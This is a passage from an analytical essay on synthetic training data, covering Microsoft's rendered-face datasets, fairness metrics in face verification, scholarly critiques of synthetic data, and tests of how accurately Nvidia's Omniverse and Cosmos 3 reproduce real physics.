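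Rendering took 48 hours on 150 graphics processors, which the team priced at $7,200.

### Results on real photographs

One test was to find 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, in photographs from the 300W collection. The error is the average distance between the predicted landmarks and those marked by people, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. For one subset of 600 photographs, the score is the share with an error above 10%.

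| Training | Error, common photographs | Error, challenging photographs | Failures in the third subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered faces | 3.09 | 4.86 | 0.50% |
| Real photographs | 3.37 | 5.77 | 1.17% |
| Rendered, no hair or clothing | 3.36 | 5.37 | 2.17% |
| Rendered, no random changes to the images | 4.25 | 7.87 | 4.00% |

With the same network and training method, rendered faces gave better results than real ones throughout. AWING, an older method trained on real photographs, did slightly better than both (2.72, 4.52 and 0.33%).

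The random changes in the last row are rotations, blur, noise and shifts in brightness or colour that the team applied during training. Leaving them out worsened the results more than removing all the hair and clothing. Rendered images are unnaturally clean, and a network trained only on clean images does badly on ordinary snapshots.

The other test was face parsing, which is semantic segmentation with classes such as skin, nose or upper lip. It was scored with F1, which is closely related to the intersection over union used for street scenes and equals $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, here multiplied by 100. On the Helen dataset, training on rendered faces gave 92.0 and training on real ones 91.6. On LaPa, rendered faces gave 90.1 and real ones 90.9. Training on 100,000 rendered faces therefore gave a slightly higher score than training on Helen's 2,000 real images and a slightly lower one than training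 on LaPa's 18,176. Both differences are under one point, and Helen has only 100 test photographs.

### Learning where people click

These scores depend on an extra step, unrelated to how the faces look, because a renderer's labels are exact but don't always match a human annotator's. A landmark on the jaw is a fixed point on the mesh. When the head turns, the cheek hides the landmark on the far side, but the renderer still records its position. A person labeling a photograph can't see that point and clicks on the visible edge of the face instead. There is also no natural line between the nose and the cheek, so human and rendered labels put the boundary in different places.

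For one landmark, let $p$ be the network's prediction, $v$ the position of the mesh point in the image, and $h$ the place where the annotator clicked. The measured error is the length of

$$p-h=(p-v)+(v-h).$$

The first bracket is the network's error. The second is the difference between where the annotators and the mesh place the same point, which better rendering would not remove. If the annotators mark a jaw point 8 pixels away from the mesh point, a network that predicts the mesh point exactly still has an error of 8 pixels.

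Wood and colleagues handle this with label adaptation. They run the network on real photographs that people have labelled, then train a second network to turn its output into the human labels. The second network receives only the predicted labels, not the photograph, so it can't do the task itself. For landmarks, the second network is very small and mainly moves the jawline to the visible outline of the face.

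| Training | Label adaptation | Error, common photographs | Error, challenging photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered faces | No | 5.61 | 8.43 |
| Rendered faces | Yes | 3.09 | 4.86 |
| Real photographs | No | 3.44 | 5.71 |
| Real photographs | Yes | 3.37 | 5.77 |

Label adaptation cut the error of the network trained on rendered faces by 45% on the common photographs, more than any other step the team tested. It barely changed the error of the network trained on real photographs, which had already learned the annotators' habits along with the task. Without this step, rendered faces would have seemed to be much worse training data than real photographs.

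The second network can correct any consistent error, whatever its cause, so some of the 45% may come from correcting flaws in the simulation. If every rendered nose were slightly too short, for example, the network would learn to lengthen the predicted noses. The phrase "synthetic data alone" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the first network, because the published scores also depended on real photographs with human labels.

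### Balanced scans, missing eyelids

The 2021 faces represented some eyelids badly. *Eyelid Fold Consistency in Facial Modeling* (Petikam, Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) found that existing face models, including Microsoft's own, blurred or lost hooded eyelids and epicanthal folds, even though the scans behind the models were reasonably balanced. In a hooded eyelid, skin hangs over the crease and hides it. An epicanthal fold covers the inner corner of the eye and is common among East Asian people.

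The cause was the way the team had fitted the mesh to the scans. A face model learns by comparing the same mesh point across people, so the crease has to lie on the same points in every scan. If two people each have a crease 2 mm deep but it lies on different points, their average face has two 1 mm dents instead of one 2 mm crease. More scans of hooded eyes, fitted the same way, would have added more dents rather than restoring the crease.

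Petikam's team defined one line of mesh points as the eyelid crease on every face. In hooded eyes, that line sits just behind the overhanging skin. The scans were too coarse for software to find it, so annotators used sliders to choose the best of 20 eyelid shapes for each scan and sculpted the eyelids that the sliders couldn't match. On 136 test scans, the retrained model had less eyelid error in every demographic group. Networks trained on faces from the retrained model also reconstructed eyelids more accurately from photographs. The definition still covers only one main fold per eyelid, but some people have several.

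The improved face went into Microsoft's 2025 successor to Face Synthetics. Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025), in *DAViD*, combined it with the system for rendering whole people from *Look Ma, no markers* (2024). They produced 300,000 images, divided equally between faces, upper bodies and full bodies, and trained networks for three tasks:

- estimating how far away each part of the person is
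- estimating which way each surface faces
- separating the person from the background, down to strands of hair.

Nobody can hand-label the distance of every pixel in a photograph, so for the first two tasks, rendering replaces expensive measuring equipment as well as annotators.

Saleh and colleagues report "no loss in accuracy" compared with much larger models, but this depends on the test. The main comparison is with Sapiens-2B, which has more than two billion parameters and was first trained on 300 million real images. According to Papernotes' *DAViD*, a third-party summary of the paper's results, Microsoft's larger model used about a thirteenth of the computation and had a lower depth error than Sapiens-2B on faces (0.140 compared with 0.158) but a higher one on full bodies (0.334 compared with 0.266). Sapiens-2B was better at estimating surface direction on all three test sets.

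### Do balanced faces give more equal errors?

Saleh's team also writes that controlling the diversity of the data can help address unfairness. Wood's main results can't support this claim, because they are averages over everyone in the test photographs. More direct evidence comes from face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, tried to build a face dataset balanced by age, race and gender. They generated the faces with neural networks instead of a renderer. One network takes a requested age, race and gender and produces a matching identity, which is a list of numbers that describes a face. A second network turns the identity into pictures. The team requested every category equally often, made about 500,000 images of 10,000 identities, and trained a face verification model on them. They compared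 it with models trained on two other synthetic datasets, Vec2Face and HyperFace, by testing them all on photographs of real people.

A verification model can make two kinds of error: accepting two different people as one, or missing a true match. The operator sets a threshold that fixes the rate of false acceptances, here at 0.1%. For each group $g$, the team then divided the group's miss rate by the overall one:

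$$\mathrm{SER}_g=\frac{\mathrm{FNMR}_g}{\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}}}.$$

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of true matches that the model misses. The middle column below comes from Balanced Faces in the Wild, a test set with equal numbers from eight groups. The last column gives the ratio for the worst-off racial group, averaged over five standard test sets. A ratio of 1 means the group fares the same as everyone else.

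| Training set | Mean accuracy, five test sets | Accuracy gap between groups, balanced test set | Worst group's miss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Face | 93.5% | 0.087 | 1.531 |
| HyperFace | 88.4% | 0.068 | 1.280 |
| SynthFaces | 76.4% | 0.043 | 1.097 |

The differences between groups narrowed, but accuracy fell by 17 points. The accuracy gap between groups is half that of Vec2Face, and the miss ratio is 28% lower, calculated from the paper's own figures (the paper reports 40%).

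A ratio between error rates does not show this loss of overall accuracy. Suppose one model misses 10% of true matches overall and 1.5 times that rate for its worst-off group, while another misses 60% overall and 1.1 times that rate for its worst-off group (invented figures). The second model counts as fairer by ratio, but it misses 66% of the worst-off group's matches, compared with 15% for the first. In the experiment, the overall loss of accuracy is about twice as large as Vec2Face's gap between groups, so the people whom Vec2Face serves worst would probably still do better with it.

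Inaccurate models also have less room to look unfair. No group can miss more than all of its matches, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the overall miss rate. On one of the test sets, AgeDB-30, half the pairs are true matches and the SynthFaces model gets 71.3% of all pairs right. If that is the best accuracy any threshold allows, then at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%

$$\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}}\ge 2(1-0.713)-0.001\approx 0.57,$$

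and no group's ratio could be higher than about 1.75. For Vec2Face, with 94.5% accuracy, the same calculation allows a ratio of up to about 9. Part of the apparent gain in fairness may therefore come from failing so often with everybody.

The comparison also cannot show how much of the change comes from balance. The SynthFaces and Vec2Face models use different networks and different numbers of images, and Karpukhin's team suggests in one place that its model was at an earlier stage of training. A cleaner experiment would use the same generator twice, once with even proportions and once with uneven ones, and keep everything else the same.

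Equal numbers don't guarantee equal variety either. When the team requested groups that were rare in the generator's own training data, many of the resulting faces looked alike, and the team had to filter them out. The team also tested Flux.2, a commercial image generator, with prompts that specified each group in turn. These prompts produced a much more even mix of groups than a generic prompt did, but the faces were less varied, with the average distance between each face and its nearest neighbour falling from 0.257 to 0.201.

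Whoever builds a set of rendered faces also has to decide which attributes to balance. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) deals with differences in accuracy linked to facial hair, which isn't one of the three attributes SynthFaces controls.

### Variety, risk and race as a setting

Jacobsen (2023), in *Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data*, identifies two promises people make when promoting synthetic data. The first is exposure to variability, meaning that engineers can generate rare faces or accidents missing from the data to make the algorithm more resilient. The second is an escape from risk. He quotes one start-up offering "10× the performance, 0 risks", and a manager at the biometrics company Idemia who says that its synthetic fingerprints belong to nobody. Jacobsen objects that risk is part of all machine learning, because every system draws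 lines between normal and abnormal that affect some people more than others.

The Microsoft results support the first promise within limits. Varying the images and adding hair and clothes reduced errors on real photographs. But the eyelids show that a generator can produce any number of varied faces and still leave out a common feature, much as CARLA's pedestrians included no wheelchair users.

The second promise is weaker. Face Synthetics does not copy any whole person, but each face has the skin of one of 200 real people, down to the pores. Their protection is that they agreed to be scanned. In 2025 Saleh's team made the more modest claim that synthetic data gives strong guarantees of provenance, usage rights and consent. SynthFaces offers less assurance on these points because its first network learned from about 50,000 real faces from existing collections and the internet. Karpukhin and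 colleagues checked that the generated identities were far from the real ones, but they don't claim a formal guarantee of privacy.

In *Generating Reality and Silencing Debate* (2024), Helm, Lipp and Pujadas argue that talk of synthetic data closes off debate. Some of the language around Face Synthetics fits this. Wood's team describes real data as slow, expensive and subject to bias, and promises "perfect labels" and "full control" over diversity. A reader could conclude that bias is a fault of photographs and that rendering cures it. The team mentions the ethics of deployment once, in the paper's introduction, and then turns to making better data. But the team also lists the size of every library, charts who the volunteers were and admits that the labels needed adapting. These details make Face Synthetics easier to criticise than most collections of photographs from the web, and the charge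 of closing off debate applies much better to the start-up's slogan.

Jacobsen (2025), in *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference*, makes a more specific argument. Critics often accuse algorithms of erasing differences between people, but he thinks synthetic data now produces differences on purpose, in a form that machines can use. He describes three aspects of this:

- Disentanglement: engineers treat attributes such as age, hair or skin colour as separate settings, and change one without touching the others.
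- Compositionality: they combine the separate attributes in large numbers, so that the algorithm becomes sensitive to finer differences.
- Normativity: the resulting mixture carries an idea of how the world ought to be distributed, and promises to get round the unfair distributions in real data.

Jacobsen's clearest example is Datagen, an Israeli company that closed in 2024. Its customers could order synthetic humans from a menu of ethnicities that included "north_european", "mediterranean" and "african". Jacobsen objects that this menu brings back crude stereotypes and separates race from the history and power that give it meaning. He fears that it could weaken efforts to challenge unfair systems, because a company can point to its diverse data.

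Disentanglement accurately describes Face Synthetics, Microsoft's 2021 program. The product of probabilities given earlier expresses it mathematically, and the 495 million hair combinations are an example of compositionality. But the program has no setting for race. The ethnicity of its faces comes from the people who were scanned, and is preserved only to the extent that the mesh can represent it. His criticism of race as a menu item applies more directly to SynthFaces, which takes a race label as input.

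The bearded feminine faces are a good example of normativity. Independent sampling produced them by accident, and the team treated them as a defect. But some women have facial hair, and a network that has to find their mouths might well benefit from those images. The engineers would be correcting the faces for being unusual, though nobody had measured whether the images did any harm.

Jacobsen's phrase "machine compatible" applies literally to the work on eyelids. People with hooded eyes were in the data all along, but the model couldn't use this difference in eyelid shape until someone assigned it to a line of mesh points. The work also counts against his more pessimistic conclusion, because a concern about fairness led engineers to change the representation itself, which is a larger step than adding more of the neglected faces.

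### What counts as ground truth

Rendered faces don't depict anyone, so it is not obvious what makes them good data. In *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) argues that the quality of synthetic data comes to depend on what the data do for a model rather than what they represent. People usually decide whether to trust a record by tracing it to its origin, but they judge synthetic data by how well the trained model performs. If a model fails on people with hats, for example, engineers add hats to the rendered faces.

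He describes Face Synthetics as an attempt to maximise diversity, with as much data on underrepresented cases as on common ones. The program doesn't quite do that, since it draws face shapes from a distribution that favours the average. It also depends on representing real faces more than his argument allows. The shapes and skin come from scans of real people, and landmark errors rose when the team removed hair and clothing. Here, data that represented faces better also helped the model more. His account better fits domain randomisation, where the training images were meant to look wrong. It also fits label adaptation, which helps because it matches the human labels used in the test, whether or not those labels are closer to the shape of the face.

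Offenhuber finds three uses of "ground truth" in recent research. It can mean the best available measure of something outside the data, as when a surveyor checks a satellite image on the ground. It can also mean whatever the labellers decided. Some researchers reject the idea of a single correct answer and treat disagreement between labellers as useful information. Face Synthetics involves two kinds of truth, the position of a point on a mesh and the place where a person clicked. When the two conflicted, the team adjusted its predictions to match the human labels, because the test would be scored against them.

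Engineers have a strong reply to these concerns. However they make the training data, they test the model on photographs of real people, so a bad simulation produces a bad score. The networks trained without random changes failed on real photographs, and no description of the dataset could have hidden that. By this standard, it doesn't matter much whether a rendered face represents anybody. An engineer can answer Niquille, who reads training sets as depictions of homes and people, that they are only practice material.

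The test sets also reflect choices people made. Changing only the labelling convention reduced the error on 300W from 5.61 to 3.09, a much bigger difference than the one between training on rendered and real images. The original labels in the Helen dataset contained mistakes. Researchers later corrected the training labels but left the test labels alone so that new scores would remain comparable with old ones. As a result, correct predictions still lower a model's score where the test labels are known to be wrong. Papernotes reports a similar problem for the 2025 models, whose predictions show wrinkles in clothing and other details that the test sets' labels leave out.

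About 88% of the pairs in AgeDB-30 are of white people, according to Karpukhin and colleagues, so a model could do badly on everyone else and still have a good average. That percentage comes from an automatic classifier, FairFace, which also supplied the race labels that taught the SynthFaces generator what each group looks like and sorted people into groups for most of the fairness tests. If FairFace puts someone in the wrong group, neither the training set nor those tests would reveal the error. The balanced test set is a partial safeguard, because people assigned its labels.

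For some tasks, people can't produce the labels needed to test a model. Wood's team also trained a network to find 679 landmarks, ten times the usual number, and noted that nobody could mark so many points consistently. The paper shows the predictions drawn on photographs, where they look convincing, but it has no human labels to score them against.

Real test sets can expose a model's errors, but only in features that somebody chose to label. The 68 landmarks in 300W trace the opening of the eye but not the crease above it, so a network could score well while getting the eyelids wrong. To measure this error, Petikam and colleagues had to devise their own score, which records how far down the crease lies between the eyebrow and the edge of the lid. They tested it on scans of real heads, on which annotators had marked the crease by hand, following the team's new definition.

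## Nvidia's Omniverse and Cosmos platforms

Most companies that train robots use simulation tools built by others. Many use those of Nvidia, which also makes most of the processors that train AI systems. Nvidia offers two ways to make a training world. Omniverse is a collection of software for building, simulating and rendering 3D scenes, and it computes motion from explicit equations. Cosmos is a family of neural networks that generate video. Nvidia claims physical accuracy for both, and other researchers have tested these claims against real falling balls and swinging pendulums.

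### A forklift in OpenUSD

Omniverse scenes use OpenUSD, a file format that Pixar developed so that many artists could work on one film at once. A scene is a tree of named objects, each with attributes such as position or colour, and it can be split across several files. One team can store a forklift's shape in one file, and another can add its mass in a second file without changing the first.

Nvidia's *Building Simulation-Ready USD 3D Assets in NVIDIA Omniverse* introduces SimReady, a class of OpenUSD assets with the labels and physical properties that most 3D models lack, and shows a forklift as an example. Such an asset could record the following:

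| Kind of information | For a forklift |
|---|---|
| Shape and materials | Chassis, mast, forks and tyres, with their paint, steel and rubber |
| Semantic labels | "Forklift" for the machine, and perhaps "fork" or "wheel" for its parts |
| Physical properties | Mass, centre of gravity, friction of each material |
| Collision shapes | Simple solids that stop the forks from passing through a pallet |
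| Joints | A mast that slides up to a limit, wheels that turn |
| Sensor response | How the surfaces look to a laser scanner or radar |

OpenUSD doesn't require all the physical fields, and leaving one empty can change the forklift's behaviour. If the file gives no centre of gravity, the simulator usually works one out from the collision shapes, as if the whole machine had the same density. A real forklift has a heavy counterweight at the back. Suppose its mass is $M$, its centre of gravity lies a distance $x_c$ behind the front axle, and the load sits a distance $x_\ell$ in front of the axle. The forklift tips forwards if the load is heavier than

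$$m_{\max}=M\,\frac{x_c}{x_\ell}.$$

In an invented example, a forklift weighs 3,000 kg, its centre of gravity is 1.0 m behind the front axle, and the load's centre of gravity is 1.2 m in front of it. The load limit is then 2,500 kg. If the simulator places the forklift's centre of gravity only 0.6 m behind the axle, the limit falls to 1,500 kg. The rendered machine would look exactly right, but an automatic forklift trained in that simulation would learn not to lift loads that the real one could carry.

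Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, loads such a scene and simulates the physics and the robot's sensors. An engineer can make labelled images with Replicator, a toolkit that works with Isaac Sim, by writing a script that sets how much each part of the scene may vary. These parts can include the forklift's position and paint, the lights, the camera and the boxes that partly hide the forklift. Replicator then renders thousands of random variations and takes the labels for each image from the assets. This is domain randomisation, as in Tobin's experiments with coloured blocks, but with a much more realistic renderer. If nobody has labelled the pallets, they appear in the images but count as background, and a detector trained on the images learns to ignore them.

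### What the format has no field for

Anyone can add any attribute to an OpenUSD object, but a "tyre age" attribute on a forklift has no effect unless the physics engine contains code that uses it. In practice, the only properties that affect the simulation are the ones that standard programs read.

Those programs treat friction as a property of a material, with one value for an object at rest and another for a sliding one. They have no standard field for how grip changes on a wet floor or as tyres wear. An engineer can imitate a wet floor by lowering the friction, but has to think of it first and choose the number.

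The format also has no standard fields for how people behave around the machine. For example, drivers look over their shoulders before they reverse, and nobody should stand under raised forks. A pallet may be too fragile to stack, even though its mass and shape suggest otherwise. Engineers can script some of this for the drivers and pedestrians in a scene, but the scripts belong to that scene. Another company that downloads the forklift gets its mass and joints but not the way people work around it.

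Nvidia writes that SimReady assets "behave as they would in the real world". The format makes this possible but can't ensure it, because a file can store a forklift's mass to six decimal places even if nobody measured it.

### Cosmos 3

*Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on the current generation of Cosmos, describes networks that take in and produce text, images, video, sound and actions. Depending on the input and the requested output, the same network can describe a video, continue it, predict the result of a robot's movement or choose the movement. Cosmos does not need a list of parts, masses or joints to do this.

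Cosmos 3's training data included almost a billion images and 400 million videos, some real and some synthetic, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). Nvidia has published five of the synthetic sets, which cover physical interactions, robots, driving, digital humans and warehouses. Cosmos 3 therefore learned partly from worlds people built in conventional simulators, and may have picked up those simulators' mistakes along with their strengths.

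Nvidia also had to decide what counts as an action, because a car, a robot arm and a person's hand have very different controls. Its solution was to record how each one moved. If the matrix $T_t$ gives the position and orientation of a gripper at time $t$, the recorded action is the change since the previous moment:

$$\Delta T_t=T_{t-1}^{-1}T_t.$$

For a gripper, the data also include how far it is open. This common format lets one network learn from cars, many kinds of robot and people wearing cameras. But it leaves out force, so a gripper pressing on a cardboard box with 5 newtons has the same recorded action as one pressing with 50 if neither moves. The format also records the actual movement, which may differ from the one the controller commanded. If a motor stalls, the recorded action is no movement.

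### Two interactive models

The standard Cosmos 3 generator produces a whole clip at once and uses the later frames to help form the earlier ones. A robot can't practise in such a clip, because its next action depends on what it sees after the last one. In October 2026 Nvidia released versions that generate a few frames, wait for the next input and continue. Park (2026), in *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션*, a Korean summary of the company's November report, describes them in detail. The two for robots work very differently:

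| | Sim-Transfer | Sim-Bimanual |
|---|---|---|
| What computes motion and contact | A physics simulator | The neural network |
| Input | Text and one type of video from the simulator: depth, object regions, outlines or a blurred picture | A starting image and 59 numbers that describe the movement of the robot's arms or the camera |
| Frames per step | 4 | 8 |
| Speed on one processor | 15.85 frames per second | 48.1 frames per second |

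With Sim-Transfer, the simulator determines whether a forklift's forks have entered a pallet, and the network only produces a realistic camera image, so any error in the simulated friction or contact remains. The image can also fail to match the scene. If the simulated forks stop 2 cm short of the pallet but the network draws them inside it, the labels will be wrong for the picture. Earlier methods caused the same problem when they painted leaves into a game's sky. Each type of input also omits some information. For example, a depth video doesn't show the printing on a box, so the network has to generate it without that information.

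Sim-Bimanual predicts what the camera will see when a two-armed robot moves. It has no separate list of objects, so a cup could vanish behind an arm or follow a gripper that never closed around it. A policy trained in it might learn that it can lift a cup without gripping it. But nobody has to model the cup or specify how a cloth folds, and conventional simulators simulate folding badly.

A university model with a similar purpose also handles unfamiliar movements poorly. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues let visitors steer two simulated arms online, and warn that the cloth "will look strange" if the arms move into areas the training data didn't cover.

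Generating video this quickly also lowers its quality. The standard generator refines each clip in 50 steps, but the interactive models use only four. Sim-Auto, a related model for driving, scored lower than the slower model it came from, and on some measures lower than Nvidia's previous generation of models. Park reports that, according to Nvidia's own document, further tests are needed to determine whether the interactive models are good enough to train or evaluate policies.

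### Why errors grow

A video world model repeatedly applies one learned rule. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) writes it as

$$z_{t+1}=F(z_t,a_t),$$

where $z_t$ is a compressed description of the scene and $a_t$ is the action. The network learns $F$ from videos, without deriving it from physical laws. At the first step, $z_t$ describes a real image. From then on it describes the network's own prediction, including any mistakes.

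Suppose that each step adds an error of $\varepsilon$ to the position of a cup and multiplies the existing error by $L$. Starting from a correct image, the error after $n$ steps is

$$e_n=\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1}).$$

Sim-Bimanual generates 8 frames per step, so ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second takes about 38 steps. If each step adds 1 mm (an invented figure), the result depends almost entirely on $L$:

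| $L$ | What happens to an existing error | Total error after 38 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It shrinks by 10% per step | 10 mm |
| 1.0 | It stays the same | 38 mm |
| 1.1 | It grows by 10% per step | 364 mm |

Errors can grow especially fast when objects touch. A 2 mm error in a cup's position hardly matters in the middle of a table, but at the edge it can determine whether the cup falls.

Ordinary training makes this worse because the network learns only from real video, but in use it has to continue its own slightly blurred output. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that Nvidia's four-stage recipe includes practice on frames the network has generated itself. The network can then learn to continue from imperfect frames without making them worse, which in this simple model means a lower $L$. The recipe also uses distillation, in which a fast network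 learns to reach in four steps the result that a slower one reaches in many.

This makes long videos more stable but not necessarily more accurate. If the slower network generates balls that fall too slowly, the faster one will probably learn to do the same, even if its videos stay sharp for minutes. With Sim-Transfer, the physics engine supplies the true state of the simulated scene at every step, so visual errors don't accumulate in the positions of objects. But they can still lead a policy to choose the wrong action, which then changes the scene.

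O'Shei considers the combination with a physics engine "far more reliable" for checking robot policies. Measurements of both kinds of system mostly support this view, but not for every material.

### Do video models learn physics?

An early test, *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), trained video generators on a flat simulated world of coloured shapes that moved, collided and fell. The researchers had written the laws of motion, so they could measure every error. The predictions were almost perfect for sizes and speeds within the range of the training videos but failed outside it, and neither larger models nor more data solved the problem. The models handled new combinations of familiar objects better if training had covered more combinations.

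The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour had the most influence on which example they matched, followed by size, speed and shape. For example, after training on red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a blue ball into a blue square. The networks were small and trained only on simple shapes, so the result doesn't show what a network can learn from 400 million videos.

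Tests of larger models have become more exact. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it doesn't obviously break. Its example of breaking gravity is a floating object, so a ball that falls at a fifth of the normal acceleration could still earn the gravity point.

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of earlier Cosmos models with correct continuations of simulated scenes, scoring the overlap between predicted and correct objects from 0 to 1. One version of Cosmos 1 averaged 0.45 over 33 frames and 0.26 over 121. This version generates the whole clip at once, so errors can grow over time even when a model is not repeatedly fed its own output. The 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 2 scored 0.27, lower than the 2-billion-parameter version's 0.32. Upadhyay and colleagues also found that balls in the predicted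 videos followed believable curves but did not accelerate at the correct rate.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested Cosmos 3 against real experiments. They filmed objects with 16 motion-capture cameras, then gave six video models a starting image and a description of what should happen. These are results from the standard prompts:

| Measurement | Real value | Cosmos 3 Nano | Cosmos 3 Super | Closest of the six models |
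|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden block on a slope, acceleration | 2.58 m/s² | 2.06 | 0.13 | 2.06 (Cosmos 3 Nano) |
| Metal block on a slope, acceleration | 2.67 m/s² | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.43 (Genie 3) |
| Falling ball, acceleration | 9.81 m/s² | 0.45 | 0.076 | 1.84 (Seedance 2.0) |
| Pendulum, time per swing | 1.06 s | 2.36 | 17.95 | 1.83 (Wan 2.7) |

The larger Cosmos model, Super, was further from the real value in all four rows. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A prompt that listed things to avoid reduced Super's pendulum figure from almost 18 seconds to 2.34, but it also made the motion of Super's wooden block fit the expected law much less closely.

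Slow motion, which is common in online videos, may explain some of the models' errors, but it doesn't fully explain those of Cosmos 3 Nano. Playing a video $k$ times too slowly multiplies a pendulum's period by $k$ and divides every acceleration by $k^2$. If slow motion were the only problem, one value of $k$ would explain all of a model's errors. For Cosmos 3 Nano, $k$ is 2.2 for the pendulum, 4.7 for the falling ball, 2.7 for the metal block and 1.1 for the wooden block, so speeding up all the videos by the same amount wouldn't correct them.

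Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, designed tests that slow motion doesn't affect. If someone throws a ball at 45 degrees and it lands at the height it started from, its greatest height is always a quarter of the distance it travels. This holds at any speed and under any gravity. Their 40 tasks also cover light, liquids, melting, magnets and sand. The score for each video is

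$$S=0.15\,C+0.85\,P,$$

where $C$, from 0 to 100, measures whether the objects stay recognisable and $P$ measures the physics. If $C$ is below 80, the physics counts as zero.

Seedance 2.5 had the best average, 57.8, and Cosmos 3 Super was third of eight with 42.5. Simple animations with the correct physics scored 97.5 for $P$, so the measuring program isn't to blame for most of the difference. Cosmos 3 Super's results varied enormously by task:

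| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Sliding blocks of different mass | 98.5 |
| Water levels in connected containers | 97.7 |
| Free fall | 34.5 |
| Charged balls pushing each other apart | 15.0 |
| Collision of two equal masses | 14.5 |
| Reflection of a light beam | 0.0 |

A perfectly steady video with a physics score of zero receives a score of 15. The free-fall score of 34.5 was the highest of all eight models. Since the free-fall test only checks whether distance grows with the square of time, even the best model often got the shape of the motion wrong as well as its speed.

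The program agreed with human rankings of two videos only 52% of the time, though people agreed with each other just 57% of the time. Small differences between models' scores therefore mean little. The low scores across a wide range of tasks are better evidence, and they fit the pattern Kang's team found. These models reproduce familiar scenes well but don't reliably apply a physical law to a new case.

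### How accurate is the physics engine?

*GAUGE* also recreated 14 of its experiments in Isaac Sim and two other physics engines, Genesis and Newton, with default settings and measured masses and friction. Real objects never move in exactly the same way twice, so Wang's team divided each engine's error by the typical difference between one real run and the average of all the real runs. A value below 1 means that the simulation was closer to the average than a typical real run:

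| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal block on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Metal block on a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Bending satin | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Fast-moving satin | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Twisting soft foam | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |

The ratio of 128 overstates the problem, because the real satin moved almost identically every time, so even a small error produces a large ratio. An engineer could also improve the results by adjusting the simulator's settings. Still, Isaac Sim was excellent at simulating sliding blocks and poor at simulating objects that bounce, bend or stretch. In its simulation of Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls, the share of the first ball's momentum that reached the last ball was only a fifth of the real share.

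On rigid objects, the engines were usually much more accurate than the video models. Isaac Sim and Newton got the pendulum's period wrong by about 10%, while the closest video model was 73% too slow. Wang's team didn't test video models on cloth or foam, where a learned model would be most useful, because the team's two-dimensional tracking couldn't measure such objects properly.

"Physically accurate" can therefore fairly describe a block sliding in Isaac Sim but not a shirt in the same scene. Docca (2026), writing for Nvidia in *Practice Makes Precise*, says accurate physics is critical for transferring skills to a real robot and describes new support for cables and cloth in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-training software. The *GAUGE* results show that simulation of these materials still needs much work.

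Nvidia's forum post *NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Is Here* claims "state-of-the-art physics accuracy" among open models. Gao's results partly support this comparison, since Cosmos 3 Super beat the open Wan 2.2 model by about seven points. But a model can outperform its competitors and still make balls fall at a twentieth of their real acceleration. It would be a serious mistake to treat the claim as a reason to use Cosmos in place of a physics engine.

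These tests measure the reality gap but not the performance gap, because neither *GAUGE* nor Gao's team trained a robot on the videos they scored. A policy might still learn something useful from a video in which a cup falls too slowly, such as where to look for the handle, and later training on real data might correct its timing.

### Datasets from two prompts

Until recently, someone who wanted labelled images of a simulated warehouse had to find a 3D model of a forklift, check its mass and write the Replicator script. In November 2026, Nvidia released tools that let AI agents do much of this work. Nvidia's *Into the Omniverse* (2026) describes employees who direct models such as GPT-6 Astra in ordinary language and review the results. One had Astra design a car suspension and set it up in Isaac Sim to test whether a robot's tools could reach the bolts. Another had it reconstruct a warehouse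 building from panoramic photographs and laser measurements, leaving out the shelves and machines.

In these examples, people still made the main choices. The developer explained that they wanted an empty warehouse so that others could try different layouts in it. A robot trained in the unmodified warehouse would never encounter a shelf, but anyone who opened the file could see why.

Cosmos Data Factory automates more of the work. Nvidia's *Build Training-Ready Physical AI Datasets with Two Prompts in NVIDIA Cosmos* (2026) explains that one prompt to a coding agent sets up the system and another runs one of five ready-made procedures, "without human steering". In one demonstration, an agent turns a single photograph of a warehouse into labelled videos of people falling. Nvidia says the tools can assemble datasets up to 60 times faster than traditional methods.

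For the falling workers, all five representation choices still have to come from somewhere:

- Contents: the photograph supplies the warehouse. If the prompt doesn't describe the workers, their age, build and clothing depend on the agent's wording and on what the video model learned.
- Labels: the system includes an automatic labelling tool. Generated video doesn't come with a renderer's exact labels, so another model has to recognise the fall and may get it wrong.
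- Appearance: the video model draws the light, the floor and the camera's view.
- Physics: the video model also determines how a body falls, and the tests above give little reason to trust the timing.
- Frequencies: the agent or the default settings determine how many people trip, slip or fall from a ladder, unless the user specifies it.

The user is responsible for the dataset but may not know about most of these choices. Suppose that 95 of 100 generated falls show a young man tripping forwards. An alarm trained on them might miss an older woman who slides down a wall, and a test set made with the same two prompts wouldn't reveal the problem.

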